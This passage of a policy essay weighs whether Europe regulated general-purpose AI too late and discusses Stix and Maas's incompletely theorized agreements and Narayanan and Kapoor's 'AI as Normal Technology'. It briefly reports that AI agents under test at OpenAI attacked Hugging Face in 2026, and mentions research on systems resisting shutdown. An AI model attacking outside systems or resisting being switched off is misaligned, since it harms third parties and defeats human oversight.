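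The dates support the view that Europe began too late. The Commission took more than five years to get from its first proposal to enforcement. The duties the Parliament added for foundation models took about three, even though the bill was already well advanced. People could use GPT-4 for more than three years before anyone could fine its developer under these rules. By August 2026, AI agents had already attacked Hugging Face. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing or training. The Commission and the courts will have to decide how far that exclusion protects a company that intends to sell the model.

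Yet lawmakers were early enough to change the bill before they passed it. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT before proposing anything and then worked at the same pace, its powers would have begun in about March 2028. The Council had also discussed general-purpose AI for a year before most of the public heard of it. Its early drafts were poor, but because of them officials understood the ten-person company's problem by the time it became urgent.

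The rules also show signs of haste. Negotiators set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations of training computation when very few models had reached it. By the middle of 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The threshold also ignores computation after training, and developers have since found that models perform much better when they use more of it on each answer. The code of practice that explains how to comply was due in May 2025 but came out in July, about three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

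On balance, Europe's delay in taking up general-purpose AI did little harm, because a suitable law was already going through its institutions when ChatGPT appeared. Most of what it did in haste can be corrected. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, and experts can revise the code. The Commission made a worse mistake in 2021, when it wrote its proposal for the systems that were then mature and left general-purpose models out. Regulating mature, narrow uses turned out to be no quicker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards for them were not ready, but left the start date of the duties on general-purpose models unchanged.

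When a law takes three to five years to make, lawmakers have to start before anyone can describe the systems it will govern. If Europe had followed Baum and Villasenor's advice to wait for specific AGI systems, its first rules would have arrived several years after those systems came into use. A defender of waiting could reply that American companies led the field without such rules and that Europe's caution may have reduced investment there, but nobody has separated the effect of the Act from Europe's older disadvantages, such as smaller capital markets and more expensive electricity.

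### Agreement without shared reasons

The EU's negotiators did not have to agree about when AGI would arrive. Someone worried about biased hiring and someone worried about dangerous future models could both want developers to document and test what they sell. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend deliberately looking for such measures. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people often agree on what to do but not on why. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what such agreements have achieved.

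They think this approach suits a dispute when two things are true. The underlying disagreement must look unlikely to end soon, and the practical problem must be urgent. They suggest several areas of AI policy:

- Norms about publishing research that criminals could misuse. Some people fear fraud and abuse now, and others fear the open release of very advanced systems later.
- Limits on military AI, on which activists from both camps had already worked together.
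- Protection against AI disinformation, since a society needs reliable information both to hold elections and to make decisions about future AI.
- Limits on opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. These threaten privacy now and might one day allow a government to fix its values permanently.

Stix and Maas also answer people who would rather wait until things are clearer. They argue that current research and policy may stay useful for longer than those people assume, and that having even a second-best rule in place is often better than reacting slowly to events. They add that the chance to act may pass as companies' interests become entrenched and the public settles on a view of AI. This resembles the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, applied to politics. Their claim that few people seem deeply committed to the case for waiting is less convincing, since Ng and Hanson defended parts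 of it for years.

Their historical evidence is thin. They compare nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 may have reduced researchers' influence, with two successes. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about the 1972 treaty. These cases illustrate the benefits of unity, but three selected examples can't show that unity caused the results.

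Stix and Maas state several objections themselves. An agreement may break down when AI changes, because nobody has worked out where the shared interest ends. It can also prevent a debate that would have led to a better policy. Anyone who proposes such an agreement already assumes that the problem is urgent, which is part of what defenders of waiting deny. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI", and then have neither a policy nor an honest argument. To prevent this, Stix and Maas recommend tying each agreement to a specific action. The White House accord only partly does this, because it requires outside audits but doesn't specify what the auditors should measure.

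In its 2016 report, the American council also looked for policies that made sense whether or not the fears about general AI were justified, and it used them as a reason to give those fears little influence. The difficulty is that measures everybody supports tend to be ones that present problems already justify. Research on whether a future system might resist being switched off had no such justification in 2016, so a government that funded only measures with universal support would have left it out.

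### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor propose another way to act without agreeing on dates. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and under human control. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations, which is usually the slowest. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow adoption further in medicine and other high-risk fields.

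They therefore expect people to have time to adapt, but they still recommend that governments build resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. A government might fund better defences for software, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and build technical knowledge among its staff. These measures are useful whether AGI arrives in five years or fifty.

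Narayanan and Kapoor are much more critical of what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting powerful AI to a few licensed developers. In their view, if only a few companies have the best models, a mistake in one affects everybody, and fewer defenders can study the technology or use it to find weaknesses. The policy also requires intrusive enforcement. So while Stix and Maas look for common measures, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some popular measures conflict and that compromise between them can fail.

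The main objection to relying on resilience is that some disasters leave no opportunity to recover. A bank can survive many small frauds and improve its defences after each one, but nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone. Resilience works against dangers that grow gradually and strike in many places, as Hanson expected AI failures to do. If a single system could do irreversible damage the first time, preventing that damage would matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this scenario speculative and think policies built around it could make matters worse.

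Another problem is that slow adoption protects people from a model only if the model does no harm before they adopt it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and no hospital or bank had to install them first. Dangers from inside a developer can therefore emerge as fast as research advances, though better-defended software, which is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme, would help against such attacks.

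In a September 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. That November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. The two groups disagree by decades about when AI will transform the world. But they agreed that AI will be a normal technology until a strong form of AGI exists, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument therefore depends more on timing than its title suggests.

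The joint essay is also a small example of what Stix and Maas proposed. Its authors all supported transparency, audits and incident reporting, and wanted governments to be able to track what AI companies are doing and to watch for any attempt to automate AI research in secret. They disagreed about how far to restrict the most powerful models, which a resilience policy can't settle by itself. Publishing a model's parameters lets more defenders study it, but the release can't be undone if the model turns out to be dangerous.
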